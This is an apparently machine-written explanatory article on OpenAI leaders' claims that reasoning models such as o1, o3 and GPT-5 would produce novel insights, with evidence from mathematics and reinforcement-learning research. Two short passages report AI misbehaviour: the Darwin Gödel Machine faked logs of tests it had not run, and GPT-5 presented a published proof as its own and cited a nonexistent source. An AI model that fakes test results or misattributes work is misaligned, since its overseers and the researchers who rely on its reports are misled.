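# OpenAI leaders' claims that reasoning models will produce novel insights

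## Reasoning models and the claims made for o1, 2023–2024

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023, its leaders and senior researchers, including chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and researcher Noam Brown, have said in various forms that AI models will discover things people did not know. They usually call such a discovery a "novel insight", a term they have not defined. They are referring to reasoning models, which are language models that learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that adjusts a model towards those of its attempts that score well. A chain of thought is the intermediate text the model produces while working towards an answer.

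OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The model is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the argument that came with it is still in use. The argument is that a model gives better answers when it computes for longer, so one that computes for long enough might give answers that nobody has yet.

### How o1 works

OpenAI's reasoning models began with a prompting trick. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk by three o1 researchers, Giambattista Parascandolo recalled a problem he had given to GPT-3 in 2021. It asked how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly added them to get 322.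 But the trick was unreliable, and the model could not keep it up for long. There was also little text that could teach a model to do better, since "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere".

Reinforcement learning works around that shortage because the model generates its own examples. According to the analyst Alan Thompson (2024), o1 writes many chains of thought during training, a check scores the answers they lead to, and the steps that led to better answers earn higher scores. OpenAI's launch post of 12 September, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives less detail. It says that o1 learns through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one isn't working.

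The o1 team had long wanted its models to backtrack when they got stuck. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematical problem-solving, described how this behaviour first appeared in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a 2 October 2024 episode of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*. A newly trained model had beaten all of the team's earlier purpose-built systems on mathematics tests. Lightman read its chains of thought and saw that, when stuck, the model would write that something was wrong, step back and look for another route. He had not expected this from a system that only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Brown said the team had long discussed how to produce such behaviour, then let the model think for longer as a baseline experiment, and the behaviour appeared "almost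 emergently".

Outsiders cannot verify some of this because OpenAI published neither the training recipe nor the raw chains of thought, and instead showed users a model-written summary. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 probably runs no separate search algorithm and does any searching within its chain of thought.

The finding on which OpenAI's later claims rest concerns test-time compute, also called inference compute: the computation a model spends on a question when someone uses it, as opposed to the computation spent on training. The launch post has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rises with more RL training in one chart and with more test-time compute in the other. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, which matters a good deal. According to figures in Epoch AI's *How persistent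 is the inference cost burden*, multiplying test-time compute by 100 took accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. If *k* is the multiple of the starting compute, the chart is roughly

accuracy ≈ 20 + 30 × log₁₀(*k*) per cent,

so each tenfold increase in compute bought about 30 percentage points, and each doubling about 9. The cost multiplies while the score only adds. RL training gave a shallower slope, from about 33% to about 66% for 100 times the compute.

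Brown had seen the same pattern in games. While working on Libratus, the poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, he found that letting the program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as an enormous increase in scale. The headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI Noam Brown stuns TED AI conference* equated it with 100,000 times more data. The search methods in such programs worked only for their own games, but o1 introduced a way of using more computation that worked on any problem someone could write down.

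### Why mathematics and code came first

More thinking time does not help with every problem. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown compared solving a Sudoku puzzle with naming the capital of Bhutan. Someone with enough time could solve the Sudoku by trying possibilities, because a correct grid is easy to recognise. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could not work it out in two years of thought, or confirm a guess. Brown used the term "generator–verifier gap" for how much harder it is to find a correct solution than to recognise one. Where the gap is wide, a model can try a solution, check it and try again.

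He said this was a big part of why o1 improved most in science, mathematics and programming. A wide gap helps during training because a computer can score millions of attempts automatically, by comparing final answers with an answer key or running programs against tests. It also helps in use because the model can check its own work as it goes.

OpenAI had exploited the gap for years before o1. *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, a late 2023 article in Understanding AI, describes an OpenAI paper on school mathematics in which one model wrote 100 answers to each problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. A small generator with a small verifier did about as well as a generator 30 times the size without a verifier. To build a verifier that could judge every step of a solution, OpenAI had to hire people to grade 800,000 steps.

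The clearest measurement comes from o1's launch post. OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random from its attempts would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no strategy for choosing among them, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The larger limit let the model submit many more attempts and rely on the contest's grader to identify the correct ones, so much of its difficulty under the normal limit lay in recognizing its best solutions.

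A scientist with an open question has no such grader. Taking a majority vote among the model's answers is a poor substitute. According to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), majority voting stops improving results before 100 samples. A vote also returns the most common answer, and a new idea is unlikely to be the most common one.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose. Brown said in the interview that, with unlimited time, one could try every possible Lean proof and eventually find one that proves the theorem. Lightman agreed that such algorithms already exist. This method works for any theorem that has a proof, but it is useless in practice. The serious question about reasoning models was how much less computation they would need than blind search to find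 a proof.

### Move 37 and the meaning of "novel insight"

Much of this talk draws on the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most experts thought the move, the 37th of the second game, was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and later analysis showed that the move was strong. According to Understanding AI, one neural network proposed promising moves, a second estimated who was ahead in the resulting position, and AlphaGo used both to play out thousands of possible continuations. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2023 that move 37 did not come from the human games AlphaGo had learned from. The program had picked out an unlikely but plausible move, then found through search how good it was.

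"Move 37" has since become shorthand for a machine finding something that people had not. A result that a company might call a novel insight can be judged on whether it is new, whether it is correct, whether it matters, and how much of it the model did. Move 37 is unusual in doing well on all four. It surprised the experts, it held up under analysis, it helped to beat one of the best players in the world, and no one suggested it during the game (although AlphaGo had first learned from human games, as Brown pointed out). Most candidates do well on some of these criteria but not others. For example, a model can write a correct proof of something already in a textbook, or suggest an experiment nobody has thought of, which then fails.

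### What OpenAI said before and at the launch

Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023 and announced that he would try to make the methods he had used in poker and other games "truly general". He wrote that "if we can discover a general version, the benefits could be huge". Running such a model might be 1,000 times slower and more expensive, he said, "but what inference cost would we pay for a new cancer drug?" He asked the same about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture about prime numbers. The quotations are from Understanding AI, which dates the post to June; the date Brown joined is from the video essay *Q\* – Clues to the Puzzle?*.

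At Cambridge on 1 November 2023, a student asked Sam Altman whether making language models bigger would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. "I think we need another breakthrough," he replied, according to the transcription in The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He expected language models to improve much further, but doubted that training them to imitate human text would give them the ability to make discoveries, which he considered critical. "If superintelligence can't discover novel physics, I don't think it's a superintelligence", he said, as quoted in Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way to superintelligence* (2023). He considered it an open question what to add to a language model so that it could discover new physics, and called answering it "our next quest".

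Altman said plainly that the existing approach probably lacked something, and he named the missing ability. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, took this as a concession that the approach was hitting a wall. That reads too much into it, since Altman also said the peak of the current hill was "still pretty far away".

Later that month, the news site The Information reported on a project at OpenAI. According to *Q\* – Clues to the Puzzle?*, the project's members supposed that language models might make "new academic breakthroughs" if given more time and computing power to respond. This is a second-hand account of a research team's hypothesis, but it shows that people at OpenAI were linking test-time compute to discovery well before o1 had any results.

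In July 2024 OpenAI gave discovery a place on an official ladder. The company showed its staff a five-level scale of progress towards AGI at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as the company's document words them:

1. Chatbots: "AI with conversational language"
2. Reasoners: "human-level problem-solving"
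3. Agents: "systems that can take actions"
4. Innovators: "AI that can aid in invention"
5. Organizations: "AI that can do the work of an organization"

Executives told employees that OpenAI was still on the first level and close to the second, according to the Bloomberg text in OODA Loop's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward human level problem solving* (2024). OpenAI's definitions, which include no dates, put invention two levels above reasoning, with agents in between, so a model could reason as well as a person and still not count as an innovator. Level 4 requires only that an AI can "aid in invention", which might leave most of the inventing to people. That makes the level easy to reach on a generous reading of the fourth question, how much of the work the model did.

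Brown returned to his question on 12 September 2024, the day o1 was released. As Thompson quotes him, he said that o1 thought for seconds but that OpenAI aimed for future versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". Costs would rise, he wrote, "but what cost would you pay for a new cancer drug?" He added breakthrough batteries to his list of examples, alongside the Riemann hypothesis. He also dropped the "if" from his 2023 post, which was reasonable because OpenAI now had a general method. Brown did not say in either post that a model would find a cancer drug, and he did not give a year.

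The argument from the generator–verifier gap also supports the mathematical example far better than the medical one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the Sudoku end of Brown's spectrum because it is very hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Confirming that a cancer drug works takes laboratory work and then years of trials in patients, and letting a model think for a week doesn't shorten that process.

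### The evidence in the autumn of 2024

Three weeks after the launch, interviewers at Sequoia Capital asked the o1 team whether they had seen a move 37. Lightman described a programming problem from the team's preparation for the informatics olympiad. The model kept using a strange method, and colleagues who knew competitive programming better than he did tried to work out why. The method solved the problem, but Lightman did not think it was "quite a, like, this is a stroke of genius moment". He thought the model had not known the proper way and had "banged its head until it found something else". The solution was correct, the model's own and perhaps new, but it mattered to nobody because an easier method existed.

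Lightman's other example was a proof that humans had already found but no AI model had. A mathematics professor who had taught him gave o1 the problem, and o1 worked out the proof. The result was therefore not new, and Lightman did not claim it was. He called o1 "close to being a useful tool for doing novel math research" and said that proving small lemmas for real research would be a breakthrough, but this had not happened yet.

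Ilge Akkaya, the third researcher in the interview, mentioned doctors and cancer researchers who were using o1 to brainstorm about genes and gene therapy, and who got "really novel ways of research to pursue". This is the only example in which anyone claimed novelty that mattered, but it is also the one with the least evidence. Akkaya was passing on users' impressions, named no idea that anyone had tested, and added that the model clearly "cannot do the research itself".

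Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at UCLA, ran his own tests of o1, including a challenging problem in complex analysis. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on 15 September, Tao reported that the model could reach a correct, well-written solution with plenty of hints and prodding, but that it "did not generate the key conceptual ideas on its own" and made some non-trivial mistakes. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The comparison went viral, and Tao complained in an *Atlantic* interview, reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that people had misread it as saying o1 was equivalent to a graduate student in general.

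Tao's test used only one problem, but it bears more directly on novel insight than any exam score does, because he kept track of who contributed what, and the ideas were his. He compared earlier models to an incompetent student and thought one or two further rounds of improvement might produce a competent one, useful for research.

Tao was extrapolating, and OpenAI's researchers said they were too. Brown told Sequoia's interviewers that the point of the release was less the model itself than "where it's headed". In his talk, Parascandolo noted that Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas OpenAI's models could think for a couple of hours at most. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky then asked what would happen if that grew to weeks, months or a year. The launch post reports exam scores, contest results and user preferences, but no discoveries.

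The curve of o1's AIME scores came from exam questions with known answers, and the model already got about a fifth of them right at the lowest compute setting shown. On an open problem, its success rate may start at zero. A paper from Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley in August 2024, which Thompson quotes, found that extra test-time compute could let a model beat one 14 times larger on problems where the smaller model already had some success. On questions the smaller model could not solve, more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) was likely to help more. Those experiments did not involve o1, and whether RL itself can extend the range of problems a model can solve came into dispute in 2025. But the results gave a definite reason to doubt that the trend in AIME scores would continue as far as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

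Training time was also a practical obstacle. When an audience member asked the o1 researchers why the model couldn't think for years, one replied that nobody wants to wait a year just to train it. Lightman was asked whether near-infinite compute would eventually settle every theorem, and said the team did not yet know how the scaling related to really hard mathematics. He said the model might need to think for a thousand years on some of the core unsolved problems.

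## The claims made for o3 and "The Gentle Singularity", early 2025

OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, on 16 April 2025, along with a smaller model called o4-mini. At the launch, Greg Brockman said, "These are the first models where top scientists tell us they produce legitimately good ..." (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*). Six months earlier, when interviewers asked about a move 37, the o1 team had offered only an odd solution to a contest problem. Brockman's claim was stronger, although he was still relaying what scientists had told the company.

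### From present fact to dated forecast

OpenAI (2025) made a weaker claim than Brockman in its launch post, which said that early testers had emphasized o3's "ability to generate and critically evaluate novel hypotheses", particularly in biology, mathematics and engineering. A novel hypothesis can be wrong, so it need not be "good and useful". The post's figures measured other things, such as how often o3 made major errors on difficult real-world tasks, which outside experts found was 20% less than o1. In the livestreamed demonstration that Kahn describes, o3 read a photo of a physics poster from 2015, searched the web for newer research and compared the results. That would save a physicist some time, but it isn't a discovery.

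Jakub Pachocki made the firmest claim of the period in May, when he told *Nature* that he "definitely" believed OpenAI had "significant evidence that the models are capable of discovering novel insights". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, which quotes him, gives no example of such an insight. In the same interview, according to Alicia Shapiro's summary, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist*, Pachocki called the current model "only an assistant that needs constant guidance". He suggested that using far more computing power on open research problems could lead to models that "are actually capable of novel research". So he thought models could already discover insights but could not yet do research on their own.

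An audience member at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference that month asked Sam Altman where value would come from over the next 12 months. According to Sequoia's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he expected 2025 to be a year of agents doing work, and 2026 to bring "more like sort of AIs discovering new stuff". He added that "maybe we have AIs make some very large scientific discoveries", or help humans make them. He called this "an off the top of my head kind of guess".

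On 2 June, at the Snowflake Summit in San Francisco, Altman made a much smaller claim with more confidence. He said he would "bet" that in 2026, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", agents would start to help people discover new knowledge or solve non-trivial business problems. The prediction would therefore be correct even if agents helped only with business problems. BigDATAwire's headline, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), left out his qualifications.

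The following week, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman published the version that people remember: "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In the adjacent sentences, he wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work and that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. The essay includes neither the "small ways" of the week before nor the "very large" discoveries of May, and it doesn't indicate how big an insight would have to be.

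Altman's sequence follows the ladder that OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024, where innovators come directly after agents. The ladder had no dates, but his forecast gave dates for two of its steps. If models were already producing useful novel ideas in April 2025, as his colleagues had said, it is unclear what was left to arrive in 2026. Altman didn't explain the difference. Perhaps a system that can "figure out" an insight develops it largely on its own, whereas a useful idea may be one of many suggestions that a scientist picks out and develops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the forecast "a bold prediction", depending on what "novel insights" turned out to mean.

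### The testimony and one named case

Nearly all the evidence came from scientists whom OpenAI did not name. Altman adds in his essay that scientists reported being "two or three times more productive" than before AI. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher too. That is a weak test, since wages adjust slowly and depend on much besides output. The larger problem with treating productivity as evidence of insight is that a scientist can write code and review literature three times as fast without the model producing a single new idea.

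One scientist did publicly describe a specific case, although it involved o1-pro, a version of o1 that thinks for longer, and not o3. Derya Unutmaz is an immunologist who engineers T cells, a type of immune cell, to attack tumours. In solid tumours such as breast cancer, T cells often become exhausted and stop working. Unutmaz asked o1-pro for ways around this that he could test on 3D-printed tumour tissue. He listed techniques it might use and suggested drawing inspiration from Battle Royale video games, in which players fight until one is left. One result, which he called Idea #9, was to expose T cells to escalating challenges, with attention to timing. The rationale was that current therapies might exhaust T cells partly by stimulating them too frequently. Unutmaz wrote that the model's ideas had left him in awe.

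Unutmaz, whose work has close to 30,000 citations, is a better judge of novelty than most. But the "first" he reported was that no earlier model had considered how the process unfolds over time, and immunologists may already have done so. The suggestion is promising because exhaustion is a serious obstacle to these therapies. It falls well short of a discovery, though, as he reported no experiment and nobody could say whether the idea was correct. Unutmaz chose the problem, the tissue, the candidate techniques and the analogy, and he picked this idea out of a series. The model seems to have supplied the point about intervals. He was also an early tester for OpenAI and known for his enthusiasm, and a commenter who discussed the case advised taking his impressions "with a pound of salt".

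### The challenge from Cole Wyeth

Early in 2025, before o3 came out, the researcher Cole Wyeth argued that language models "have never done anything important". They had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, he wrote, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". This was puzzling given how much they had memorized, because a person who knew a fraction of it would surely have noticed a connection that others had missed.

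Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking for counterexamples and offering one he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup, which fixed it. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had copied it, but he could not find it anywhere, even knowing what to look for. Demski drew only the "weak conclusion" that the number of insights was above zero.

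He also had a reason to expect more. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris. This shows that a model can put together a fact that none of its training examples contain. But Demski acknowledged that the researchers already knew the answer.

Other people offered stronger candidates. In DeepMind's FunSearch project, a language model wrote millions of programs while an evolutionary search kept the best ones. A few of them constructed a "cap set", a set of points with no three on a line, with 512 points in eight dimensions. Mathematicians were already interested in the problem. One sceptic called FunSearch "a very non-central example" because the model was a component in a larger system. In a paper by the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, language models proposed an interesting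 conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it than the mathematicians had. But the mathematicians had proved it first and had picked the good proof from among many bad ones, and the result may already have been known.

Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. One participant objected to how sceptics assigned credit. Mathematicians also think of several half-baked generalizations and discard most of them, the participant argued, so if a model proposes ideas and a person discards the bad ones, they have made the insight together. If the person gets all the credit until the model can do everything alone, the model's eventual success will look like a sudden jump. This seems right to me as a description of the work, though it makes it harder to establish that "the model discovered it".

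"Precisely zero" was therefore probably too strong even when Wyeth wrote it, but nobody in the discussion cited an important insight that came mainly from a general-purpose language model. The claim no longer holds. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, found that language models had made novel discoveries across many domains.

### Doubts about the June essay

Several reactions to Altman's essay concerned the kind of thinking discovery requires. *sam altman thinks ai will have novel insights next year* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, cites Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, who had argued that current systems cannot ask great questions. Kenneth Stanley, a former OpenAI research lead, considered generating creative hypotheses a harder problem than building agents, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will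 discover new ideas*. Wolf's objection limits how much of the work a model can do, but it doesn't rule out novel insights, because a model could still answer a question someone else asked, as Andrew Wiles did when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on Brockman's claim published by the American research institute RAND, is more sceptical about whether anyone could settle the matter. Its author had found no case of a language model making a new conceptual discovery. The author argued that it is easy to produce correct new results by chaining together known facts, but hard to find an interesting one, and that researchers judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. The author predicted years of dispute over how much credit a model deserved, and expected the easiest successes to come in pure mathematics, where a computer can check the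 proof.

Kahn (2025) noted in *Past the event horizon?* that others accused Altman of hype, but thought new research on the Darwin Gödel Machine might support him. This coding program repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that work. Over 80 generations, its score on a programming benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. This supports Altman's remarks about AI improving AI more than his forecast of novel insights. Benchmark scores showed which changes had worked, and even so the program sometimes faked logs of tests it had not run.

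### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

At the Snowflake Summit, Altman also explained why he expected more from reasoning models. He said that repeated attempts at a hard problem could already produce "much better answers", and that a company that spent a thousand times more compute on each of its problems would see "amazing results". Repeated attempts help only if the model can produce the right answer. In the same month as the o3 launch, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning enables a model to produce answers it couldn't before.

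They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In an invented example, a base model (the model before RL) has a 1% chance per try of solving each problem in a set. After RL, the model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The RL-trained model does far better on a single try. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving each one at least once, while the RL-trained model still solves only 80% of them. The base model overtakes it at the 161st try. RL has made the model far more reliable overall, but the model can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

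Yue and colleagues compared openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better when given one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. During one training run, the average score on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries fell.

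Lucky guesses might explain this, because a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest school-mathematics questions that the base model had answered correctly. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one chain was sound. They also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which means training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the model's range, but a company with the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

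This does less damage to OpenAI's claims than it first appears to. Yue and colleagues measured what is new to the base model, but a discovery only has to be new to people. If a base model would prove an open conjecture once in 10,000 tries, and RL raises that to once in ten, the proof is still a discovery. The higher success rate matters most where there is no automatic grader, because a biologist can look into ten suggestions to find a good one but not 10,000. The finding does count against the hope that RL alone will lead a model to ideas far outside what it absorbed in pretraining.

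RL might get stuck when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, because training then has nothing to move the model towards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones that give no signal, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues came in May 2025 from ProRL, a project that ran RL for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL presented evidence that prolonged training can bring out behaviours that the base model does not show even under extensive sampling. In September, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reported a similar result on synthetic programming problems that the base model never solved. Training with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards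 failed on these problems, but in successful runs the model explored for a long time without progress and then suddenly found a working method.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) best explains why the two sides disagreed. The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They pretrained the models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied RL to problems of different lengths. They measured success in 128 tries, counting a solution only if every step was right.

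| Test problems | What RL did |
|---|---|
| 2–10 operations, as in pretraining | Improved single tries, but added nothing at 128 tries |
| 11–14 operations, just beyond pretraining | Raised success at 128 tries when RL used problems of this length |
| 15–20 operations, far beyond pretraining | Also raised success at 128 tries when RL used problems of 11–14 operations |

The gains reached 42% in the best case, but disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or so hard that the model almost never succeeded. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested mathematics and code, which pretraining had already covered well. A model might still go a long way in steps, since problems just out of reach come within reach as it improves, but it needs the component skills to begin with. RL did not carry over to a new type of story problem when that type made up 0.1% of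 pretraining or less, but it did at 1%. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that RL combined skills in new ways if the model already had the component skills, and otherwise only amplified what was there.

These are toy problems, and results from real models have so far looked more like the original finding. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, taking eight answers per problem. The share of problems that only the RL model solved exceeded the share that only its starting model solved by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and 3.5% of them held up. The sample included ProRL's second version. At the length limit used in its training, its entire gain in physics came from finishing its answers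 before reaching that limit.

Yang's starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, so RL had less to add. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also from October 2026, still calls the question debated. None of these experiments included o3, and outsiders could not repeat them on o3 without access to its base model. Yue and colleagues had suggested that much more RL, and training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce the new abilities they had failed to find. OpenAI had done some of both with o3, using about ten times as much training compute as for o1 and teaching the model through RL to search the web and run code.

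## GPT-5, the Erdős problems and a more modest forecast, late 2025

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI staff began to back their claims with specific results that outsiders could check, nearly all of them in mathematics. Most came from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, or GPT-5 Pro, a version that runs for longer before answering.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The earliest result came in July, when an experimental model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. It worked without external aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, not in Lean. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to grade the proofs, and the three who read each proof always agreed.

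This result is relevant to discovery because it was achieved without an automatic grader, which o1's gains had largely depended on. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with the three-person team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei said that the early sign of success had been progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". The team gave few details of the method but described it as general-purpose. If it is, reinforcement learning might also help with questions that have no answer key.

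Wei contrasted the contest, where contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem, with research, where the same people might later spend 1,500 hours on one. He thought the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, were "still very far away". Noam Brown added that testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month. Wei also said that models were better at problems that take many small steps than at those requiring "leaps of insight". He thought hard combinatorics problems, such as the sixth problem of that year's contest, often required such leaps. The model used a great deal of compute on that problem and then gave no answer. This pleased the team, because professors had complained to Brown that earlier models would give a convincing but wrong answer instead.

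Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also compared the hours spent on contest problems with the months spent on research, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced on 21 July. He called the result "immensely impressive", then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He listed obstacles including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He did not predict how long a proof would take, and he allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

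### The convex optimisation bound

In August, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck reported that GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in a recent mathematics paper. The paper concerns gradient descent, the standard way to find the lowest point of a function *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *η*∇*f*(*x*ₙ).

Here ∇*f* is the slope and *η* is the step size. If *f* is convex (bowl-shaped) and *L* is the fastest rate at which its slope can change, the method is certain to work for step sizes below 2/*L*. Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani asked a new question about the method, namely which step sizes make the plot of *f*'s value after each step convex as well. When that curve is convex, no step lowers *f* by more than the one before.

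The first version of their paper proved that step sizes up to 1/*L* are safe and that some above 1.75/*L* are not, which left the range in between undecided. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked for a better condition. After about 17 minutes, it produced a proof that step sizes up to 1.5/*L* are safe. If *D*ₖ is the gain from step *k* and Δₖ is the change in slope during it, the model combined three standard inequalities to show that

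*D*ₖ − *D*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2*L*) − *η*) ‖Δₖ‖².

The last factor is a square and cannot be negative, so the gains never grow as long as *η* is at most 1.5/*L*. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. But Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani had already posted a second version of their paper, which proved the same for *η* up to 1.75/*L* and settled the question.

The model does not seem to have copied them. Bubeck inspected its reasoning for web searches and found none, and its proof differs from theirs, which needs a clever weighting of several inequalities. He estimated that some experts could have found the 1.5/*L* proof in hours and that most would have needed a few days. The proof was correct, but people had already proved a stronger result. When Bubeck wrote up the experiment in November, he called it a "warm-up" and put it in a chapter on rediscovering known results. He added that OpenAI's internal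 models, which can reason for a few hours, had since derived 1.75/*L* from the question alone.

### The ten Erdős problems

The claim that damaged OpenAI most was about the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. Bubeck's first post, on 12 October, was about GPT-5's skill at searching the literature. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI and Harvard, then wrote that the model had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades".

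Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and that "open" on his website meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post then disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised (Nusca, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). Bubeck acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions but argued that searching the literature is itself hard (TechCrunch, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, 2025).

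He had a good case, which Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) set out a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. At the end of October, Bloom's website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. In practice, "open" meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. Mehtaab Sawhney, who ran the searches with Sellke, had worked as a graduate student on a problem that turned out to have been solved in 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

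Some of the solutions were hard to find. Problem 515 asks whether a certain integral is finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper settles it through a more general theorem about a different class of functions, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. A keyword search would probably have missed both. Bloom himself wrote that the model's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough", and Terence Tao considered such time-saving work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder.

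None of the ten solutions was new, though, and Weil's claim depended entirely on their being new. Such a mistake is harder to catch when GPT-5 presents a published proof as its own. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested Gopalan for years. After several faulty arguments, one of which cited a forum post that did not exist, it produced an elegant proof. The two were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without identifying the source. Bloom caught Weil's error as soon as he saw it, but an expert could easily publish a proof like this one as new.

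### The GPT-5 science paper

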